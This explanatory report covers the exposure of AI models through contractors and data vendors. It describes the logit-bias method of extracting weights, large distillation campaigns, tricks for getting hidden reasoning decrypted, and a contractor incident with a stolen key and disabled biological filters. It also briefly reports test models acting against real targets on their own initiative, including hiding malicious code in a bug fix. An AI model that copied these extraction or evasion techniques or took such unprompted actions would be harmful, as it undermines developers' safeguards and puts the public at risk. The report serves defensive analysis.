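Contractors who can't open the weight files still receive the model's answers, and there are two known ways to use those answers to copy something from the model. Model extraction uses the answers to calculate some of the weights exactly, but in published work it has recovered only a tiny fraction of any large commercial model. Distillation uses the answers to train a second model to behave like the first. It recovers no weights, but developers say rivals use it on a huge scale.

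### Calculating weights from answers

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract exact weights from commercial language models through their ordinary query services. Their method uses the last step of the model's arithmetic. By that point, the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's width, usually a few thousand. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed table of weights, or matrix, to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

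logits = W × v

Here v is the hidden vector, which has h numbers, and W is the matrix, which has h columns and one row for each token. A vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens or more, so the model turns v into a much longer list of numbers.

This limits which lists of logits the model can produce. In a model with three tokens and a width of two, the three logits are a point in three-dimensional space, but every point lies on the same plane because two numbers determine it. Once an observer has seen two points in different directions, every later point is a mixture of those two. In a model with a width of 2,048, each of the first 2,048 lists of logits normally adds a new direction and later lists add none, so counting the directions gives the width.

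The team tried this on six models with public weights, and the count was right or off by one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The same data reveal most of the information in W. The observer can recover W only up to a linear change of coordinates, because they know the plane but not which directions on it the model uses as its axes. For any invertible h × h matrix G, a model with last layer W × G and hidden vector G⁻¹ × v would produce exactly the same logits, so the observer can't tell from the logits which version is the real one.

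Commercial services didn't return complete lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities, which are logits shifted by a constant, for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the whole list by using the bias to bring different tokens into the top five. OpenAI gave them permission to test five models and confirmed the widths they found.

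| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

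These prices are low, but they cover only the last layer, which is a very small part of a large model. In a larger model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the last layer has 8,192 × 128,000 weights, or about 1.05 billion. That is 0.1% of a model with a trillion weights. The layer can't run the model by itself, because it only converts the hidden vector into scores, and computing that vector requires the other 99.9% of the weights. The team's best method recovered roughly four logits per query, so extracting a layer this size would take about 260 million queries.

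Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers before the last one, because the operations between layers are non-linear and the outputs no longer lie on a flat plane. Older methods can copy entire networks, but only small ones of a simple type. Theorists have also studied when queries are enough to learn a whole language model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) covers hidden Markov models, a simple kind that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1951, and a broader class that includes them. This foundational work is a long way from an attack on a commercial model.

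OpenAI and Google both changed their services after the team warned them. The paper suggests several defences, such as removing the bias setting or refusing queries that combine it with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. A developer could also add random noise in extra dimensions to make the model look wider than it is. All the paper's attacks on real services used the bias setting, though some didn't need log-probabilities. The team warned that other settings might leak logits too, and that hiding logits completely could be difficult in the long run.

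A page for rating answers has no such settings and shows contractors only text, which blocks the known method. In theory, a contractor could estimate each token's probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the token appears. But finding the model's width requires values for more tokens than the model is wide, which means thousands of tokens, nearly all extremely unlikely to appear. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10% would take around 100 billion attempts.

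A vendor-run platform needs more care, because the vendor's server has an API key. If the key allows log-probabilities or biases, the vendor's engineers can use them even when contractors can't. The developer should switch these settings off for any key it issues for ratings.

### Training an imitator

In distillation, the original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Someone sends the teacher many prompts, saves its answers, and trains the student to produce them, one token at a time. The student usually starts as a capable model. It can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and its weights end up nothing like the teacher's.

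Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When a rival does it covertly and without permission, Anthropic calls it illicit distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a series of such campaigns.

A student learns best what the transcripts show, such as how to fix a certain kind of software bug. Anthropic found in its own research that students also improved at reasoning in general, which can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when few of the transcripts are about those subjects. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over. Some of them, such as programs that block dangerous requests, are separate from the model, and a student won't learn to refuse from transcripts that contain no refusals.

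The most valuable material for copying a model is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the second scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. So hiding the full reasoning makes the student weaker, but a student that gets only summaries can still be quite good.

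Copying a model by training on its answers is difficult. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that researchers have often seen a teacher model's answers make a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Working out how to use the answers is itself a research problem. Distillation also requires computing power and a good model to start from, so a contractor who has saved conversations is more likely to sell them than to train a model on them.

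### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. Anthropic said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers, in effect as a reward model.

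Later campaigns were larger. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported. By September, its count for Alibaba had reached 151 million. The September report gives these figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
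| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The companies mostly got access through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen API keys and pass customers' requests through them. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their own users' questions to Claude, returning Claude's answers as their own, and saving exchanges for training.

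On 30 September, OpenAI described a similar campaign against its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model would reproduce reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. Google has reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

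The US government has made the same accusation. In an April memo, the White House alleged that campaigns based mainly in China used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies by name.

It is fairly clear that someone collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but less clear how much the accused companies gained. Anthropic competes with them, and its counts and attributions come from account records that outsiders can't inspect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' show how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole. Interconnects considers the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact, and Zhipu's case supports this. Anthropic attributed more than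 3 million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu, but most of these cleaned up material the company had already collected.

### How much could contractors supply?

A contractor who spends five minutes on each exchange, including reading and rating the answer, can complete about 100 in a long working day, or 25,000 in a year of 250 working days. A script that sends 300 prompts a day, which a platform with a generous daily limit might allow, could collect about 110,000 exchanges in a year.

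No single contractor could do what the largest campaigns did. At 25,000 exchanges a year, one contractor would need 16 years to match Xiaomi's campaign and about 6,000 years to match Alibaba's. All of Anthropic's contractors together produced 133 million exchanges in eleven months, fewer than Alibaba allegedly took in three months.

A group could match the smaller campaigns. Forty contractors working by hand could produce 400,000 exchanges in 100 working days, and the script alone could match the campaign against Google in about eleven months. Even smaller collections may be useful, because Anthropic found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

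A rival has little reason to recruit contractors if it can buy the same model's answers through a proxy service. Contractors are more useful to it when the model isn't on sale yet. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report all targeted generally available models, and the company had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public couldn't use. A contractor's account might be one of the few ways a rival could query a model like that.

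A vendor that runs the platform can collect far more than any of its contractors, because every answer passes through its server. If 3,000 contractors on a project each had 50 exchanges a day (an illustrative figure), the server would handle 150,000 a day and pass Xiaomi's total within three days. The vendor would also have the contractors' ratings, which are good training data for a reward model. It could collect all of this from the work the developer ordered, without sending any suspicious queries.

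There is already a market for such transcripts. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from third-party data vendors, which had got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Nothing suggests that these vendors also supply Anthropic with human feedback. But a vendor that keeps the answers from a developer's model could sell them too, so a contract should limit how long it may keep them and what it may do with them. Limits on queries don't prevent this, because the copying happens after the model has answered.

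### Defences at the query interface

A daily limit on each account is the simplest defence, and it works best when a single account sends many queries. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts averaged around 850 exchanges a day each, which a limit of 300 would have cut by almost two-thirds. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13, which is normal for a contractor, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop ordinary work.

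Developers therefore have to look at many accounts together. Anthropic uses account metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts, so that it can act against all of them. Banning accounts one at a time does little good, because Just Security describes replacements appearing within hours. It also describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests to make patterns harder to spot.

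Pooled detection reduces privacy on a public service, as Carlini and colleagues warned, because the developer has to store and compare everyone's queries. On its own rating platform, a developer probably logs all conversations anyway and knows which task each contractor was assigned, so it can check whether the prompts fit the task. It can't do this for paying customers, who might be asking for any reason. Fake contractors are also harder to create than fake API customers, because each one has to pass the vendor's vetting and do acceptable work, while a proxy service may need only a disposable email address and a virtual card to open an account.

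Contractors' legitimate work can look a lot like distillation. Developers pay experts to write difficult problems in programming and reasoning, the subjects that distillers want most. Hundreds of people on a project may send similar prompts because they all received the same instructions. Red-teamers may even be assigned to try to get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. A dishonest contractor on one of these projects could do the assigned work properly and keep a copy.

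Automatic classifiers help, but they produce false alarms. According to 许, Anthropic's classifier for detecting attempts to extract reasoning flags fewer than 0.1% of requests by mistake. At the volume of Anthropic's contractor platforms, 0.1% would be about 400 false alarms a day. The rate could well be higher there, because red-teamers' work involves writing unusual prompts. Blocking a flagged request may be acceptable at that rate, but suspending the contractor who wrote it would be unfair without further evidence.

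The developer can also withhold the model's reasoning. Anthropic's programming interface returns it in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the fix, which is that the interface now returns an error if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed. This check applies to all accounts on Anthropic's newest models, but only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on some slightly older ones. It forces some honest customers to rewrite software that shortens or edits long conversations. On several models, reasoning can also be reused only by the account that produced it or one linked to that account.

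A rating page can avoid this problem by keeping the reasoning on the developer's server and sending the contractor only the final answer. But contractors who judge the reasoning have to see it, and the reasoning is what distillers most want. A careful developer would give that work to fewer people, with lower limits.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to 许, the company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, losing meaningful revenue. But the 90 to 99% reduction is in reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story. That figure doesn't measure how many ordinary answers distillers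 still collect, and those are what a contractor can copy from a rating page.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, also describes several layers of defense: changes to how the company trains its models, safeguards on individual requests, detection of distillation campaigns, and enforcement.

A developer could also make the model's answers bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes changing how a model chooses its next token, so that its text remains likely under the original model but harms student models trained on it. This may suit a public service, but it is a poor fit for human feedback because the developer wants ratings of what the model would normally write. Altered answers would train the reward model on different text.

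Developers may have better legal protection against contractors than against customers. The research organisation LawAI argues that a model's ordinary outputs are hard to defend as trade secrets, because anyone with an account can get them. It thinks the case would be different for hidden reasoning or token probabilities. Customers can't get answers from an unreleased checkpoint, and contractors' confidentiality agreements would help show that the developer made reasonable efforts to keep those answers secret, as trade secret law requires.

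## What happened when contractors used models they were not assigned?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering events up to 15 July, discloses two failures on the platforms where contractors talk to its models. A few contractors got hold of an API key and used models that weren't part of their work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Separately, the filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms for eleven months. Both failures ended in April 2026.

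The missing filters and the contractors' misuse of the key were separate problems, though they involved the same platforms and overlapped in time. The missing filters were Anthropic's mistake and affected contractors who were doing their jobs. The contractors with the key broke the rules, and because the filters were missing, they also reached Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards.

### Eleven months without filters

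Anthropic first released models with these filters, or classifiers, in May 2025, but the filters didn't run on the human feedback platforms until April 2026. Before then, the only safeguard against dangerous requests from contractors was the models' own training to refuse them.

The cause was the internal-use flag that turned off both blocking and logging. A request to a model typically carries labels like this one, which software uses to decide how to handle the request. Traffic from the feedback platforms carried the internal-use label, perhaps because Anthropic's own teams worked on the same infrastructure. As a result, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the report, as quoted by The Next Web.

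There can be good reasons to exempt some users from blocking, and Anthropic openly does so, but the missing record probably explains why the gap lasted so long. With no flags at all, it looked as if nobody on the platform ever asked about weapons. If the records had continued, red-teamers alone would have produced a small but steady number of flags, and someone would probably have asked why none of those conversations had been blocked.

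In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers of defence, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026): access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of the model's outputs, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. The last three depend on detecting suspicious conversations, and the internal-use label seems to have disabled much of that detection at once, leaving Anthropic to rely on access controls.

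Under the non-binding plan, Anthropic would vet partners itself before adjusting their safeguards, whereas it had left it to the vendors to vet contractors.

Anthropic had been concentrating on universal jailbreaks, which get past the filters for most questions in a field. Its February risk report had a section on them, but contractors didn't need one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) argues that if someone got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they went around them rather than tricking them.

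### What the vendors checked

Many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to the August report. CB-1 appears to be Anthropic's label for people who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats new kinds of weapon as a separate threat and associates it with better-resourced groups, so CB-1 actors should be the easier of the two to stop.

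This isn't very surprising, because a vendor mainly needs to know whether applicants are who they claim to be and whether they can do the work. Someone who wants help with a pathogen could pass both checks honestly, with a real passport and a real biology degree. Finding out what people intend is much harder, and a vendor that hires thousands of people for short projects doesn't have the time or much reason to try.

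The best protection may have been that nobody outside Anthropic, and apparently nobody inside, knew the filters were off at the data vendor. Someone looking for an unfiltered model had no special reason to apply there, and a contractor could find out only by asking the model for something it should not provide. This makes harm less likely, but a developer can't rely on it, especially after publishing the story.

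### How much the review rules out

Anthropic later reviewed the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of them could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. Claude Sonnet 5 did the first pass and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff then read the 62 that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate red-teaming, and a random 30 of the 378 from red-teaming.

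Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That is probably right, but the review is less conclusive than its totals suggest.

Staff read only about 8% of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic set the others aside mainly because of who had written them. This is a problem for red-teaming, the role in which Anthropic thought someone with bad intentions could have been hired, because that person's questions would look just like the assigned work. If all 30 transcripts in the sample were harmless, no more than about 34 of the 378 were harmful, at 95% confidence. That is reassuring about red-teamers as a group, but if one dishonest red-teamer had written five of the 378, the sample would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

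The earlier screening was limited too, because Sonnet 5 apparently judged only what people had typed and could have missed an innocent-looking question that got a dangerous answer.

Anthropic is confident partly because most conversations were short, and it thinks serious help with a weapon requires repeated interaction over weeks. But 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, and someone could spread a project over dozens of short chats. Anthropic wants to keep customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days for a similar reason. As ai.rud.is explains, requests that look harmless one at a time can add up to a weapons project or a hacking campaign. The published results of the contractor review count transcripts, not people, so they don't show whether any contractor spread a project over many chats.

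thezvi also doubts that it has to take weeks. Anthropic relies partly on its models' poor strategic judgement, which would make them bad guides to a whole weapons project. An attacker who is stuck on one particular problem may not need strategic advice, though, and a single exchange might be enough to solve it. The disagreement is really about what would-be attackers lack. If they need guidance throughout, short conversations are reassuring, but if they need one missing fact or technique, the length of a conversation is poor evidence of how much it helped.

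In February, while the filters were still off for contractors, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as very low. Because of the discovery, it now thinks the risk at that time was low. This change is hard to interpret because, as thezvi notes, the terms don't seem to have strict definitions. In August, Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but that was because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

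Anthropic also thinks the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues" that it doesn't know about. The same report contains some evidence for this, since filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had the wrong settings for several generations of models. And thezvi recounts how models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, which Anthropic noticed only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Such mistakes bother thezvi because of how long they last and how many conversations they affect.

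### The stolen key

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, and had used it to access models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests.

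Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Mythos Preview was exposed for two weeks in total, so those 90 minutes made up less than half a percent of the exposure. Earlier detection would have shortened the exposure far more than a faster response.

A key that worked for only one model would have prevented much of this. Expiring keys would have helped less, since contractors who could exploit the flaw once could perhaps have used it again to get a new key. Anthropic could also have set an alert for whenever someone used a vendor's key to query a model outside that vendor's current projects. Such an alert requires only a list of which models each project uses, not a program that judges whether a conversation is dangerous.

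According to Anthropic, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. The access went through the vendor environment, not the production API. This is what should happen if the systems are properly separated. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's claim, though none of the critics disputes it.

However, the incident was a fairly mild test of the separation between vendors and model weights. Nothing published suggests that the contractors tried to get the weights. They did not stumble on them while using their key, but a determined attacker with the same key might have looked for further flaws.

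Anthropic's published plans from 2024 included close monitoring of access to its model weights, with automated detection and fake weights as bait. These measures would have been of little use against people who only wanted a model's answers, because anyone with a working key can send ordinary prompts without access to the weights.

### What the contractors could do without the weights

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of what people could do by querying it. The model had found a security flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and Mozilla had used it to find and patch 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Fortune (2026). Attackers could also look for flaws by querying the model, without needing its weights.

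Anthropic's later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 has broader filters and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. The restriction therefore consists entirely of filters and access controls. If the filters fail and the wrong person gets a key, protecting the weights doesn't preserve the restriction.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute give some idea of what an unfiltered model of this kind can do. In July 2026 the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, including Mythos 5. It had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on their own initiative, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project by hiding it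 in a genuine bug fix. The contractors used an earlier model than Mythos 5, and their key may not have come with the tools that made these actions possible.

Protecting the weights limited how long the contractors could use the model. Anthropic could cut off their access on the day it found out, which would have been impossible if they had a copy of the weights. But it couldn't take back the answers they had already received. Anthropic reviewed the logs and rated as low the risk that the model had helped them with weapons. thezvi agrees that such use was unlikely and would worry most that someone had collected the answers to distill the model.

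### Was it the group in Bloomberg's report?

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. The group's members shared information about unreleased models in a private Discord channel. They had apparently guessed the model's web address from those of earlier Anthropic models, according to an article in The Next Web that month.

Developments Today's *Anthropic Reviews Reported Access to Restricted AI Model*, a weaker source, adds that the group used information from public code and mentions a data breach at the vendor Mercor. The group reportedly combined what it had learned with the access of someone who worked at an Anthropic contractor. A source claimed the group's members wanted to try new models and meant no harm.

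| | Anthropic's August report | Accounts from April |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the model | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors | A small online group |
| How they got in | A flaw in a platform, which gave them an API key | A guessed address and access through someone at a contractor |
| How long | Several weeks, including about two with Mythos Preview | Two weeks by the time of Bloomberg's report |
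| Damage | No access to weights, customer data or core networks | No evidence of impact on core systems |

There are good reasons to suspect this was the same event. The group reportedly gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model and exactly two weeks before Bloomberg's report. A reporter asking for comment could have been the "outside tip". The two routes are also compatible, since a web address is normally useless without a valid key or login, which a contractor could have supplied.

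But the match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. If any misuse of Mythos Preview began around its announcement and ended in April, it would have lasted between a few days and about three weeks. Published descriptions of the August disclosure don't mention an online group, and the April accounts don't mention a flaw in a data collection platform. None of the sources connects the two, so the question remains open.

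If there was only one event, people who had never worked for a vendor also used Mythos Preview, and the description "a few contractors" leaves them out. If there were two, Anthropic lost control of access to the model twice in about a month.

### Criticism and repairs

Lindner told Fortune, in an interview about the April report, that America's adversaries probably had access too, arguing that if some random online forum could get in, China already had. It's reasonable to infer that a capable state could have got in the same way, but this doesn't show that one did. A state might also have tried to steal the weights. Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections would stop the most capable states, which thezvi considers unacceptable for models as strong as Anthropic's latest.

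Other critics focused on everyday security. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (Dempsey, 2026) includes advice from Jeff Brown, a specialist at the advisory firm IANS. Brown wants companies to stop treating a "preview" as less critical than a finished product. He says they should manage keys, web addresses and departing contractors' accounts as strictly as logins to their live systems, and rehearse for an attacker with lasting access to a model that can find unknown security flaws. The advice is sensible, though closing old accounts wouldn't have stopped contractors who apparently still had assigned work. A regular review of which keys could reach which models might have stopped them.

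Anthropic has published few details of its fixes. It closed the route to the key in April, and the period without filters ended the same month. Its admission that someone dangerous could probably have got a vendor job applies only to the time before April. This suggests that screening has since improved, but the press accounts don't describe any new checks.

Keeping customers' conversations for 30 days should make it easier to detect stolen keys. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks involving compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. But if Anthropic had kept the contractors' conversations for only 30 days, its contractor review could have covered about one of the eleven months.

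Nobody outside Anthropic had publicly checked its account of the two failures when the report came out. After a policy change in late April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an external review of risk reports, but it hadn't requested one. Anthropic had Claude review the report's assessment of misalignment, with access to internal messages, documents and code, but the contractor incidents are in a different chapter.

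Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web reported that, as of mid-August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from tests, but that disclosure was about the models' behaviour, not what contractors could access. Without comparable disclosures, it is hard to compare companies, and it would be unfair to judge Anthropic more harshly just because it published more. thezvi, who criticises much of the report, had expected mistakes at least as bad and was glad that Anthropic disclosed them.

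Other developers that exempt their own staff from filters and let contractors use the same systems could easily have made the same mistake. They could check in an afternoon by logging in as a contractor, sending a prompt that the filters should block, and seeing whether they get an answer and whether the attempt is logged.

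## What is exposed when a data vendor is breached?

A data vendor that never receives model weights still holds its customers' instructions, scoring guides and tasks, along with identity documents and recordings of its own workers. In March 2026, hackers breached Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. None of the accounts cited here mentions stolen weights, but Meta stopped working with the company.

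### How the attack reached Mercor

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs send queries to many companies' AI models through one interface. It has nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Attackers uploaded two tampered versions to PyPI, the public site that distributes libraries for the Python programming language.

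Sources give different dates. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), a notice from the library's maintainers, says the tampered versions went up on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and stayed up for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the problem to PyPI, also gives 24 March, so that date is almost certainly right. The maintainers updated their notice on 27 March, which may explain the later date.

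Forty minutes is long enough for about 88,000 downloads at LiteLLM's average rate, though many of those would have been older, clean versions.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used to check its code. The tampered versions searched each computer for passwords, cloud logins and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. In one version, the malicious code ran every time Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Companies that had set their systems to install only a specific older version of the library didn't receive the malicious code.

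This code stole credentials, not documents. Someone presumably then used the credentials to get into Mercor's systems, but when Nolan wrote about the breach on 2 April, it wasn't clear how.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

By 1 April, Mercor had confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, called Mercor the first organisation to admit it was a victim of the campaign. Mercor didn't say what the attackers took.

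Lapsus$, a group known for extortion, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of data, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*, or as much as four terabytes, according to Nolan. The larger claim is made up of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents.

The Next Web presents the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but other outlets attribute the number to Lapsus$. According to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page on the case by the law firm Hausfeld, one of the lawsuits against Mercor repeats the breakdown but cites public reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures. teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody had verified the amount of data or its authenticity.

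Lapsus$ posted samples that included what appeared to be Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The group therefore probably had some of Mercor's data, but the samples don't show that it had four terabytes.

The thieves very likely didn't get any model weights, although Mercor hasn't published a list of what they took. Mercor had no need for weights, and Lapsus$, which was auctioning the data, would have had a strong reason to advertise a leading developer's model. The claimed size doesn't rule out weights, since four terabytes could hold two copies of Kimi K3.

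It is less clear who the thieves were. Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP. Researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain why one group planted the code and another advertised the data. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* finds that the evidence points to TeamPCP, despite the claims made in Lapsus$'s name. Both attributions could be right if TeamPCP broke in and Lapsus$ handled the extortion.

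### How customers and workers responded

By 4 April, Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as Wired first reported. A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause and said the company was investigating.

OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated. It said the breach didn't affect its users' data, but it was still checking its proprietary datasets, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Anthropic declined to comment, though GRC Report says it was also reviewing its exposure. The three companies may have had different amounts of material at Mercor, so Meta wasn't necessarily more cautious than the other two.

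Lisa Gill filed the first lawsuit on 1 April, accusing Mercor of failing to protect more than 40,000 people from identity theft and fraud. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reported at least four class actions. By 22 April there were at least seven, according to Bindley (2026) in the Wall Street Journal.

Beyond the breach, workers allege that Mercor monitored their computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded job interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims in these lawsuits and calls them speculative.

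The breach hasn't put investors off. Mercor's valuation has doubled since then.

### What a vendor knows without the weights

TechInformed reports that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools its projects can use. A project's instructions and discussions may therefore be spread across several services, each with its own logins and sharing settings.

In June 2025, Business Insider found thousands of pages of Scale AI's project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were confidential manuals that described weaknesses in Google's chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should help fix them. Files for an xAI project called Xylophone included about 700 conversation prompts, and other files contained contractors' private email addresses. Scale said it would investigate, and it turned off public sharing.

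A month later, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet for Surge AI contractors helping to train Anthropic's models. It listed websites they could use as sources, such as Bloomberg, and others they had to avoid, including The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said a vendor had created the list without its knowledge. If so, the leak exposed Surge's working methods more than Anthropic's, but readers could easily have mistaken the list for Anthropic's policy.

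A competitor could use a stolen scoring guide to have its own models grade answers by the same standard. A set of tasks can be valuable by itself. At the prices Barber and Denain found, 1,000 training tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million. A developer that paid extra for exclusivity loses it if a thief sells the tasks to a rival.

The tasks may also reveal what a developer plans to release. If a vendor suddenly recruits hundreds of accountants to write spreadsheet problems, its client probably wants its model to improve at accounting. Pass rates reveal more. If the developer tells the vendor that its unreleased model solves 3% of one set of problems and 60% of another, anyone who steals those pass rates gets a fairly good idea of the model's strengths. These are inferences from how the work is done, and nobody has confirmed that Mercor lost such data.

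A breach can also expose credentials, which attackers can use for further break-ins. LiteLLM's maintainers told affected users to treat every credential on their machines, including API keys, as stolen. Those keys could include one that gives a vendor access to an unreleased model, though no source cited here reports that this happened at Mercor.

The harm may last much longer for workers than for developers, who can write new tasks and cancel a key. The lawsuits allege that the breach exposed Social Security numbers, screenshots of workers' computers and facial biometric data, which workers can't change. The stolen files could also weaken vendors' identity checks, since someone with a contractor's passport scan and interview video has much of what they need to impersonate that contractor.

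### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

RAND's 2024 security levels cover only model weights. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026), extended them to know-how. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes methods for choosing training data and for training on human feedback but excludes raw datasets. A file of 10,000 ratings is therefore not an algorithmic insight, though the reasoning behind what to have rated could be. Scoring guides and task designs are probably somewhere in between.

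How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. The first three make a scoring guide hard to protect. It may be only a few pages long, every contractor on the project has to read it, and its contents may be spread across documents, chat messages and people's memories.

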